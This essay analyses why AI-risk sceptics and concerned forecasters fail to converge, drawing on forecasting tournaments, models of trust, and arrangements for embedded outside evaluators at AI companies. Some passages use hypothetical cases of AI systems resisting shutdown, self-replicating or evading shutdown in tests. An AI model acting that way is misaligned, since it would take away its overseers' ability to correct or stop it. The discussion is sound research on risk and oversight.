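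To measure trust, an experimenter would have to keep the result the same and change only the author's name. For example, researchers could read a report that an AI system had resisted being switched off during a test. Some would see no author, some the name of a well-known member of the concerned camp and some the name of a well-known sceptic. Suppose sceptical readers start at a credence of 0.05 and move on average to 0.15 if the report is anonymous, but only to 0.08 if it carries the concerned author's name. They would have discounted the named report by 70% relative to the anonymous one.

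Other participants should read a reassuring result under the same names. If trust depends only on agreement, sceptics will discount a reassuring result from a concerned author as heavily as an alarming one. If they discount only the alarming one, they may be reacting to the result itself or suspecting the author of exaggeration. The experiment could use real names, because researchers from different camps sometimes write together. An experimenter could show only one of a paper's authors, as Huber and colleagues did with the Nobel laureate's finance paper. The same method would work for safety and ethics researchers judging an audit of an AI system.

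The participants would need to hold a wide range of risk estimates to show whether the discount ever reaches 1. The experimenter could also let them choose which reports to open, to detect people who avoid the other camp's work altogether. Testing them again a year later could show whether their distrust had lasted.

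## What happened when forecasters argued about AI risk

In 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran two projects in which people with high and low estimates of AI risk tried to persuade each other. Neither project measured trust directly, but both recorded how far apart the two sides' estimates were and how little they changed. In the second project, participants also said whose opinions would change their minds.

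### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters are people whose short-term predictions have been unusually accurate. The experts included AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and people who study threats to humanity in general. According to an account Hadshar wrote with the institute, participants deliberated in four stages and had incentives both to forecast accurately and to write persuasive explanations.

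The table gives the median estimates for AI. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| By 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for the risk of extinction from other causes, such as nuclear weapons and disease, but the difference was much larger for AI. Neither group persuaded the other much.

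Some readers doubted that the tournament was a fair test of argument. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never really encountered the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and that a couple of months spent discussing it alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb it. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant, Damien Laird, wrote that people posted fewer comments as the tournament went on.

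The two groups had often agreed about the near future. Superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, earlier than either group expected.

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's short-term questions. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. But both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Language models scored much higher than either group had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

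Someone who judged sources by their record would now have a reason to trust the experts a little more about the speed of AI progress. The record is much weaker evidence about extinction, because a person can expect rapid progress and still think that people will keep AI under control. The scores for the 2022 forecasts also can't show whether the two groups' views have since moved closer.

### Eight weeks of argument

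The institute's second project, in April and May 2023, was an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which people who disagree try to find out what divides them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, and a peer-reviewed version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

The organizers recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament (nine superforecasters and two experts), who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The other 11 participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the organizers expected them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

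The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy of less than a trillion dollars a year.

The sceptics first read a series of Holden Karnofsky's essays on AI risk, along with other material that Open Philanthropy's staff had suggested. Most of them also attended question sessions with outside experts. Both groups debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls, each person had to summarize the other's view before the two looked for questions that might divide them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

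| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Many people changed their estimates, but often for reasons unrelated to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered theirs and none raised them. Three of the six said that, after the release of GPT-4, governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously than these participants had expected. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

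Not counting the typing error, 15 of the 22 revised their estimates. Among the scholars surveyed for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that beliefs had changed in their own collaborations, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. The AI group may not have been unusually open to persuasion, because stating a number reveals small changes that people might not otherwise mention.

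Part of the gap came from the extreme definition of a catastrophe. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the sceptics' median rose to 1%. But the concerned group's median was 32%, so the two sides disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive.

The organizers chose participants because they disagreed, so the gap doesn't show how far apart AI researchers usually are. The medians of 5% and 10% in the AI Impacts surveys fall between the two groups. The study had no comparison group that followed the news for eight weeks without debating, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of GPT-4. The estimates date from 2023, and the same people might give quite different ones today.

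### What would change their minds

Much of the project was a search for cruxes, short-term questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the long-term risk. The organizers started with about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into forecasting questions that would be settled by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and what they would estimate the long-term risk to be if it happened.

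Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by how much a person could expect to learn from the answer, as a share of what she would learn from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would occur. Suppose Alice puts the risk at 20% and thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. She would raise her estimate to 28% if it did and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. That question scores about 2%, which was relatively good for this project.

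The table shows how the median participant would respond to some of the events. METR is an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned (25% at the start) | Sceptical (0.10% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% |
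| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 6% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least a 5% chance | 28% | 1% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned side judge that there is a theoretical solution to alignment | 2% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 40% | 0.20% |

The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the sceptics and alignment researchers for the concerned participants. The groups' other top questions had little in common. Concerned participants wanted to know about progress on alignment, while sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and whether AI systems would seek power in practice.

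The median person in each group said their estimate wouldn't change if the American economy grew 4% a year, if opinion on AI split along party lines, or if the law required AI systems to be tested.

The METR question did the most to bring the sides together, though its effect was small. Rosenberg and colleagues considered all 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. In the median pair, the sceptic, whom they called Blake, started at 0.2% and the concerned participant, Yael, at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR found the dangerous abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake to 0.22%, widening the gap to 30.3 points. If it didn't, Yael would drop to 19.4% and Blake would stay at about 0.2%, narrowing the gap to 19.2 points.

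Yael thought there was a 31.5% chance of such a finding, and Blake thought 15%. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these into a single probability of about 22%, which makes the expected gap about one point smaller than before. With Yael's own probability, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because a coherent reasoner can't expect an answer to lower her own estimate on average, and Blake's estimate barely changes either way. With Blake's probability, the expected gap is 20.9 points. The answer would therefore bring them closer on average only if Yael had overestimated the chance of a dangerous finding.

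The sceptics' low initial estimates also limited how much they could expect those estimates to change. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a one in ten chance that she will later put it at 1%, so expecting only a small change doesn't show that she is closed-minded.

### Agreement about the next thousand years

The two sides agreed much more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave an 88% chance. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045. The median sceptic expected this in 2450, and three sceptics said it would never happen.

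The sceptics expected that some important tasks would still require people, that robots would develop more slowly than software, and that society would take time to adopt new machines. They also thought people might build powerful AI but decide against using it widely. The median sceptic gave this a 20.4% chance of happening by 2100, while the median concerned participant gave it 4%.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, which covered extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a severe fall in human well-being.

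| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| From 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| From 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median.)

Many sceptics considered the risk serious. One wrote that the policy response should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, since both were far too high.

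The remaining disagreement seemed to involve more than AI. Sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the fact that many species died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which sceptics considered a poor guide to the future.

Each side could also make the other's conclusion seem unlikely. Sceptics argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong, and concerned participants replied that survival would require many things to go right. If extinction needed six independent steps, each with a 50% chance, the probability of extinction would be 1.6%. If survival needed six independent successes, each with an 80% chance, the probability of extinction would be 74%. Neither calculation is realistic, since the steps affect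 one another, but two people who know the same facts can reach very different estimates by choosing different starting points.

Some readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary of the project asked whether the difference was one of temperament. One suggested that people who predict a break with history need a long argument, while those who expect more of the same can point to the past. Another agreed but thought this didn't help the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. He added that failing to persuade people chosen for their forecasting record was itself strong evidence against the argument. This resembles the higher-order evidence that Pallavicini and colleagues think Laputa's inquirers ignore. However, superforecasters earned their record on questions about the next few months or years.

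### How far apart the camps are in the model's terms

In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, two people ignore each other's evidence once the distance between their beliefs, d, times the mistrust multiplier, m, reaches 1. We can therefore use the median estimates from the adversarial collaboration to calculate how large m would have to be for the two camps to ignore each other. The last column of the table below gives the ratio between the two groups' odds, which the model doesn't use.

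| Claim | Concerned | Sceptical | d | m needed to end all trust | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% | 0.25 | 4.0 | 333 |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 20% | 0.12% | 0.20 | 5.0 | 208 |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 0.31 | 3.2 | 47 |
| One of the wider set of bad outcomes before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 0.27 | 3.6 | 6.5 |
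| World economy grows over 15% in a year by 2070 | 43% | 2% | 0.41 | 2.4 | 37 |
| US government requires testing before AI is deployed, by 2030 | 80% | 10% | 0.70 | 1.4 | 36 |

On the central question, the camps would ignore each other completely only if m were about 5. The highest value in O'Connor and Weatherall's main simulations was 3, at which the camps would discount each other's reports by about 60%. An m of 5 would also mean that someone who put a probability at 50% ignored everyone who put it at 70%, which is hard to believe of real researchers. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimates of extinction risk were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, so m would have to be about 38 for those two groups to ignore each other completely.

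These figures depend on measuring distance by subtracting one credence from another. On a log-odds scale, which compares odds by their ratio, the final medians are as far apart as credences of 6.5% and 93.5%. If trust depended on log-odds distance, matched to credences in this way, it would run out at an m of about 1.15.

But log-odds can exaggerate differences between people who all consider something very unlikely. At the end of the project, the sceptics' forecasts ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, a ratio of about 20,000 in their odds. On this scale, the two most distant sceptics were much further apart than the median sceptic and the median concerned participant, but it seems unlikely that those two sceptics trusted each other less as a result. Subtracting the probabilities instead puts the most worried sceptic, at 2%, only 0.4 percentage points from the least worried member of the concerned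 group, at 2.4%.

The choice of scale can change which disagreement looks larger. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the camps as closer on the wider set of bad outcomes than on existential catastrophe. For outcomes before 2100, the camps are closer on the wider set when measured by the ratio of odds, but further apart when measured by d, which is 0.27 for the wider set and 0.20 for existential catastrophe.

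People may also judge each other on several questions together, as in Weatherall and O'Connor's model of factions. The final medians on existential catastrophe, economic growth and mandatory testing give a combined distance of √(0.20² + 0.41² + 0.70²), or about 0.84. Trust would then reach zero at an m of 1.2, well within the simulated range. This result depends heavily on the choice of questions. The groups nearly agreed on others, such as whether AI would match people at most mental work by 2100, but adding those questions would not reduce the distance under the straight-line rule. The questions also bear on one another, unlike those in the model.

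### Disbelief or a different reading

The camps' failure to converge isn't by itself evidence of distrust. In the bandit model, even fully trusting agents need a steady supply of new results to converge, but the participants mostly exchanged arguments about facts that both sides could look up. With only a small amount of shared evidence, fully trusting agents would also have stayed far apart after eight weeks.

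The camps also didn't seem to be divided mainly because they hadn't heard each other's arguments. At the end of the project, each side listed the best arguments for the other's position, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had written. A reader of the institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' list left out the concerned participants' argument that survival would require many things to go right. Some participants also complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

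The groups' answers to the question about alignment researchers show their distrust most clearly. If three of the five researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would lower their own from 25% to 6%, while seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change theirs. One sceptic said that these researchers seemed to think very differently from him, and that his response would depend on why they had changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the two groups largely do not trust each other's analyses.

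The question was a poor test of the sceptics' trust, though, because the researchers would be moving towards the sceptics' own view. Someone who already puts the risk at 0.1% has little room to go lower. In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, sceptics ignore distant colleagues even when the evidence supports the sceptics' view, so the result fits the model. But it fits a sceptic who had already reached that conclusion just as well. It would have been better to ask sceptics what they would think if the researchers doubled their estimates.

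The reverse question was fairer because the superforecasters in it moved towards the concerned side. Concerned participants expected to learn something from that, but only about a fifth as much as from alignment researchers, by the project's measure. Part of the difference may arise because people can more easily guess what sort of evidence would have changed a colleague's mind.

The sceptics do not seem to have distrusted the other side completely. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organization, yet the median sceptic would raise her estimate tenfold if METR or a similar group found the dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues found that sceptics were generally unmoved by theoretical arguments but would respond to a real-world demonstration. This suggests that they distrusted the other side's reasoning more than its data, whereas O'Connor and Weatherall's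 agents doubt whether a reported result is real.

One sceptic argued that such a finding might not matter much. The AI might only barely have these abilities, it might never use them outside a test, and the finding might lead people to strengthen their safeguards. Someone who trusted METR completely could share these doubts, because they are about what the result would mean for humanity.

Participants also disagreed with members of their own group about what evidence meant. Rosenberg and colleagues asked what world economic growth of more than 15% would imply for the risk from AI. Ten of the 22 thought it would mean more danger, eight thought it would mean less, and four saw no connection. Some took such growth as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous, and others as a sign that people could control powerful AI. Among the concerned participants, six thought the risk would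 fall and five thought it would rise, so distrust of the other camp can't explain their disagreement.

Different interpretations of the evidence therefore explain more of what happened than disbelief in reported facts does. Distrust may still have helped prevent the two sides from agreeing on an interpretation, if participants gave less weight to one because it came from the other side. These responses were predictions about hypothetical events, and most participants spent only about ten minutes on each question, so the responses may not match how people would react to real news.

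### Where the comparison with the bandit model breaks down

Agents in the bandit model can try B as often as they like and count the successes, but forecasters can't run repeated trials of human extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe existential risk forecasting as a field where feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term substitutes for long-term outcomes are hard to find.

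Waiting provides little evidence either. Suppose a concerned person thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100, spread evenly over time, while a sceptic thinks the chance is close to zero. The concerned person gives a decade about a 97% chance of passing without catastrophe, so seeing one pass favours the sceptic by only 1.03 to 1. In the running example, a single report of seven successes in ten favoured B by 5.06 to 1. If the danger increased as AI improved, early years without catastrophe would be even weaker evidence.

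The lasting sceptics in the model also have no new results of their own. In the AI dispute, however, both sides can watch the same systems develop, whatever they believe about the risk, and a sceptic may even be building them.

The model's other weak point here is its fixed threshold for action, a credence of 0.5. By that standard, the median concerned participant, at 20%, and the median sceptic, at 0.12%, would both act as if the catastrophe were not going to happen. But people take precautions against events they consider unlikely. If a precaution is certain to prevent a catastrophe and costs 1% of what the catastrophe would destroy, it is worth taking whenever the risk is above 1%. If it only halves the risk, the threshold is 2%.

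*Big bang, low bar* uses the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA launched in 1986 despite engineers' warnings, to make the general argument that the larger the possible disaster, the lower the probability that justifies taking a warning seriously. An obvious objection is that anyone could then block any project by claiming it had a tiny chance of causing an enormous disaster. The paper replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is true of the concerned group's estimates, but it wouldn't persuade the sceptic who started at 0.0000001%.

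The camps could therefore be much further apart on whether to act than on the size of the risk. With a threshold of 1%, someone who put the risk at 20% might be 95% sure that the precaution was justified, and someone who put it at 0.12% only 5% sure. Their distance on that claim would be 0.9, and they would stop trusting each other at an m of about 1.1. With a threshold of 0.1%, both would favour the precaution and might hardly disagree.

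## What could bring the camps closer

In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, a community stays divided because its sceptics have lost all trust in the believers and no longer test B themselves. They might change their minds if the evidence came from someone they still trusted, or if they judged sources differently. The AI dispute may need other remedies too, because the forecasters in the 2023 project disagreed more about what evidence meant than about whether it was real.

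### A neutral body

For the Lyme dispute, O'Connor and Weatherall suggest having a neutral party review the evidence. Independent researchers, perhaps convened through the US National Science Foundation, would write survey articles and meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Physicians who distrust the other side might still trust these researchers, whose beliefs are closer to their own.

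O'Connor and Weatherall didn't simulate such a body, but we can apply their formula to one. With m = 2 and success rates of 60% and 40% as before, a sceptic at 0.27 ignores believers at 0.99. If a mediator at 0.6 reports seven successes in ten, the sceptic discounts the report by 66% and moves to 0.40.

The mediator learns from the same result and his credence rises to 0.88, so the sceptic discounts his next report by 97%. That second report of seven successes moves her only to 0.41, and she ignores the third. She still ignores the believers too.

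Other arrangements work better:

| Who reports to the sceptic at 0.27 | Her credence afterwards |
|---|---|
| A believer at 0.99 | 0.27 |
| A mediator at 0.6, once | 0.40 |
| The same mediator, twice | 0.41 |
| A mediator at 0.6, with three results pooled into one report | 0.51 |
| Two mediators at 0.6, one after the other, the second unaware of the first's result | 0.62 |
| A fellow sceptic at 0.30, once | 0.63 |

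Sceptics are most easily persuaded by a fellow sceptic, but if he also trusts only those who agree with him, he would ignore the believers' trials and have nothing to report. He can help only if he judges the trials by their methods.

The table rests on the optimistic assumption that the sceptic compares her belief with what the mediator believed before seeing the result. Someone who reads a meta-analysis learns its conclusion at the same time as its evidence. If the sceptic judged the mediator by his new credence of 0.88, she would ignore even his first report. A meta-analysis also contains no new trials, so anyone who doubts the original data has reason to doubt the summary.

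The AI dispute already has something like a neutral body. The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned a series of reports on the evidence about general-purpose AI. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) produced the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with more than 100 experts, who had full discretion over its content. An advisory panel included nominees from 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union.

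Bengio and colleagues list as contributors both Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and Sayash Kapoor, who expects its effects to be gradual, like those of earlier technologies. If readers trust a joint report as much as they trust the contributor whose view is closest to their own, a mixed group like this should persuade more people than a group of moderates.

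The International AI Safety Report 2026 makes no specific policy recommendations (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, 2026), which may help it keep readers' trust. In Weatherall and O'Connor's model of factions, a disagreement about policy would add to the distance between reader and mediator. If the mediator at 0.6 also differed from the sceptic by 0.4 on a policy question, the distance between them would rise from 0.33 to √(0.33² + 0.40²), or about 0.52, and the sceptic would ignore the mediator.

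Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has a public position of his own, and said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". Sceptics who associate the report with him may discount it, though seeing Kapoor's name among the contributors may make them less likely to. Finding out how readers responded would take a survey of both camps before and after they read the report.

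A group can also pretend to be neutral. In 1954, the heads of major tobacco firms created the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, supposedly to investigate the health effects of smoking. It was a propaganda operation that selectively shared misleading results, but O'Connor and Weatherall point out that people who received its findings had little way to tell it apart from other sources. Both camps are therefore right to ask who chose a neutral panel and who pays for it.

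### Hiding the source

Removing authors' names should help when people discount reports because of who wrote them, but only if readers can't infer an author's side from the report itself. In the bandit model they can, because only agents who favour B test B.

Suppose the sceptic at 0.27 thinks the author's credence is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1. With m = 2, she would discount a report of seven successes by 85% on average and move to 0.33. Three such reports would take her to 0.53, and she would start testing B herself. If she knew that everyone still testing B was almost certain it was better, anonymity would make no difference.

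Researchers may also find it hard to hide which community they belong to, since a reviewer could often guess it from the abstract. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the vocabulary of papers on AI ethics and AI safety. They found terms for injustice and lack of recourse only in the ethics papers, and terms for catastrophic risks and backdoor attacks only in the safety papers.

Experiments on peer review show that names affect judgments. For *Reviewer Bias in Single- versus Double-Blind Peer Review* (2017), Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin had each paper submitted to a computer science conference judged by two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't. Reviewers who saw the names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors or from leading universities and companies. Like the experiment with the Nobel laureate's finance paper, this one tested the influence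 of prestige. A test of the polarization model would have to hide whether the author agreed with the reviewer.

The closest evidence is the experiment with the NASA climate graph, in which liberals and conservatives learned less from one another when the screen showed party logos or political identities.

Anonymity also hides good reasons for distrust. A misleading study from the tobacco committee would have looked like any other if the committee's name had been removed. As a compromise, reviewers could assess a study's methods before learning who wrote it, and then consider the authors' interests.

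### Trusting sources by their record

O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that, instead of judging sources by their opinions, scientists could become wary of those whose evidence persistently differs from that of most others. This is harder, but it would protect scientists from misleading sources with less risk of dividing the community.

Suppose nine honest researchers and one firm each report a hundred trials of B, which succeeds 60% of the time. The honest researchers will mostly report between 50 and 70 successes. If the firm reports 30, its result is about six standard deviations below the expected 60. Even a sceptic who thinks B is worse can see that the firm's result is far from the other nine, whatever she thinks of the researchers' opinions.

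The rule depends on most sources being honest and independent. If firms supplied seven of the ten reports, the three honest researchers would look suspicious. The first researcher to use a better method would also look suspicious.

Scientists could also judge sources by whether their predictions came true. Zhang and Rand's participants revised their view of the other party's competence after seeing its record, but volunteers in Marks and colleagues' experiments still overrated like-minded guessers.

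Even an unbiased listener learns slowly from a forecaster's track record if good and poor forecasters do almost equally well. Suppose a sound method gets 70% of short-term questions right and a poor one gets 60%. A forecaster is then only about 1.5 times as likely to get 14 out of 20 right with the sound method as with the poor one.

People also disagree about what a forecasting record shows. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI progress accelerating rapidly once AI systems automate AI research. The same team's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the quantities they had forecast were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace.

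A comment published on Second Thoughts argues that the 65% figure mostly reflects benchmark scores, data centre construction and the like, which don't directly measure what AI can do in the real world. According to the comment, the forecasters themselves estimated that the boost AI gives to people's work was only 17% of what they had predicted, although the leading companies' revenue had reached 80% of the prediction. A reader could use these figures to defend the scenario or to dismiss it.

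Rosenberg and colleagues expect a similar problem in 2030, when most of their forecasting questions will have answers. They leave open how far people should trust a camp's estimate of the risk by 2100 if that camp turns out to have been mostly right about the AI of 2030.

### Agreeing in advance what a result would mean

Opponents can reduce this room for interpretation by agreeing on a test before anyone knows the result. They decide who will run it and how, and each side states its Bayes factor for every possible outcome. Neither side can then call an unwelcome result meaningless without contradicting the number it gave.

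Even if the camps agree on the Bayes factor, their estimates may not move closer. Suppose they start from the 2023 project's final medians, 20% and 0.12%, and agree that an AI system is 60% likely to evade shutdown in a test if an existential catastrophe is coming and 20% likely to do so otherwise. If the system evades shutdown, the Bayes factor is 3, the estimates rise to 43% and 0.36%, and the gap roughly doubles. If it doesn't, the estimates fall to 11% and 0.06%, and the gap nearly halves.

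The two camps now respond to the evidence in the same way, but it would take seven independent results, each tripling the sceptic's odds, to bring the sceptic above 50%. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that when people disagree this much, probably no single question can be expected to reduce their disagreement much, because if one existed they would already disagree less. They propose also looking for unlikely events that would dramatically change one side's estimate.

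Two groups with very different expectations have tried to find such tests. Asterisk published their joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in November 2025. One group was Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, three of the people behind *AI 2027*. The other was two critics, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. The researcher Nicholas Carlini organized the collaboration and wrote the first draft of the statement.

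Participants at a two-day workshop in July 2025 looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Both groups thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.

That makes it harder to find out who is right. If both views give an event a 90% probability, its Bayes factor is 1, so seeing it happen supports neither side. The groups also disagree about what success on benchmarks would mean. Kapoor and Narayanan think benchmarks measure real work poorly, and expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The other three agree that benchmark scores exaggerate AI's usefulness, but think they exaggerate it less. They regard some benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

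In the statement, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if developers build and deploy "strong AGI" within a decade. The statement defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. It sets no equally clear test for the other side, although a decade without strong AGI would count against that side's view. One reader asked both groups what evidence in the next two or three years would change their minds most.

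They also agreed on several policies. All five think that:

- independent auditors should regularly evaluate advanced AI systems during and after training
- whistleblowers need stronger protection
- current AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical infrastructure
- rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous.

The two groups can support these measures for different reasons, so they don't have to agree on the probability of a catastrophe before acting together. But the people who were willing to meet and write jointly may have trusted each other more than most people in the dispute do.

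The five promised to develop measures that would show which of the two futures was approaching. In May 2026, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) proposed a more demanding kind of test than the usual benchmarks. AI as Normal Technology's piece of the same title describes a plan to run such tests regularly through a project called CRUX, with collaborators from government, universities and non-profits. Narayanan is among the paper's 18 co-authors, but Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen are not, so the proposed test doesn't appear to be the joint measure the two groups had promised.

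### Measurement by outsiders

Opponents who agree on a test still need someone they both trust to run it. In the bandit model, a sceptic who trusted an outside tester completely would raise their credence that B is better from 0.27 to 0.65 after one report of seven successes. An outside tester could also keep testing B after everyone else had stopped. In the AI dispute, much of the evidence is inside a few companies, so outsiders can't simply repeat the experiments.

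In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give independent evaluators inside the company the same access as employees. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), a team from METR has begun to receive employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

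Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes the terms for METR's six evaluators. They have a desk at Anthropic and access to internal tools, but not to customer data, legally privileged discussions or, in general, the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. It can require them to remove details in a few categories fixed in advance, but they can say publicly if they think it has made them remove too much.

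OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI says the agreements meet its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on AI safety that several companies signed in September.

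Outside evaluators still depend on AI companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation and already has a joint business group with the firm. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that anyone embedded in an AI company should have no other significant business with it.

Employees must also feel free to talk to the evaluators. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, but two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. If other employees believe those two, they may tell evaluators less.

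These safeguards protect evaluators from the companies' influence, but they don't ensure that evaluators are neutral between the camps. Anthropic says an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it examines. A sceptic may worry instead that people who have built their careers on testing for dangerous AI will be too ready to find it. METR grew out of an AI safety organization, although the sceptics in the 2023 project were willing to take its findings seriously. A team that included a well-known sceptic might persuade more sceptics.

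Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute specific safety claims made by the developer. Both camps could use this method to agree on tests in advance, with each stating which claim it doubts and what finding would change its mind. Apollo adds that evaluators will achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if the developer's decisions don't depend on what they find.

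### Contact and joint work

More contact between the camps would show each camp more of the other's evidence. This should help if they are divided because they exchange too little evidence, but not if they no longer trust each other. It would backfire with people who anti-update, meaning that they respond to evidence from those they distrust by moving their beliefs in the opposite direction.

Experiments on exposure to opposing views have had mixed results. For *Exposure to Opposing Views on Social Media Can Increase Political Polarization* (2018), Christopher Bail and colleagues paid American Twitter users to spend a month following an automated account that reposted messages from politicians, media organizations and other prominent figures on the opposite side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative one became slightly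 more liberal, but the change was not statistically significant.

In another experiment, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for a month in 2020. The title of their paper gives the result, *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*. The two experiments used very different material. A stream of short messages from political opponents may provoke people, whereas hours of news coverage can give them facts they had not heard. Both concerned politics, so they are only a rough guide to how researchers would respond to technical evidence.

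Putting people in the same place may achieve little by itself. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe conferences where the AI safety and AI ethics communities hold separate, parallel sessions, and panels where each community states its priorities without discussing the disagreement. They recommend that researchers work together on specific problems instead. Their recommendation concerns the safety and ethics communities rather than the concerned and sceptical camps, but some of the shared problems matter to both disputes.

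Among the 163 papers that engaged with the other field, the most common theme was what it takes to establish a claim about safety, which appeared in about three-quarters of the papers from each side. Ethics researchers complained that many benchmarks don't clearly define what they measure. Safety researchers warned that a method meant to detect whether an AI system represents a statement as true might only be detecting words such as "not". If the two sides worked out together what such tests can show, they could more easily agree in advance on what a result would mean.

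Another shared problem is that one community's safeguard can undermine the other's aims. For example, methods for reducing toxic language have made some language models more biased against marginalized groups. Fully assessing such a trade-off requires expertise from both communities.

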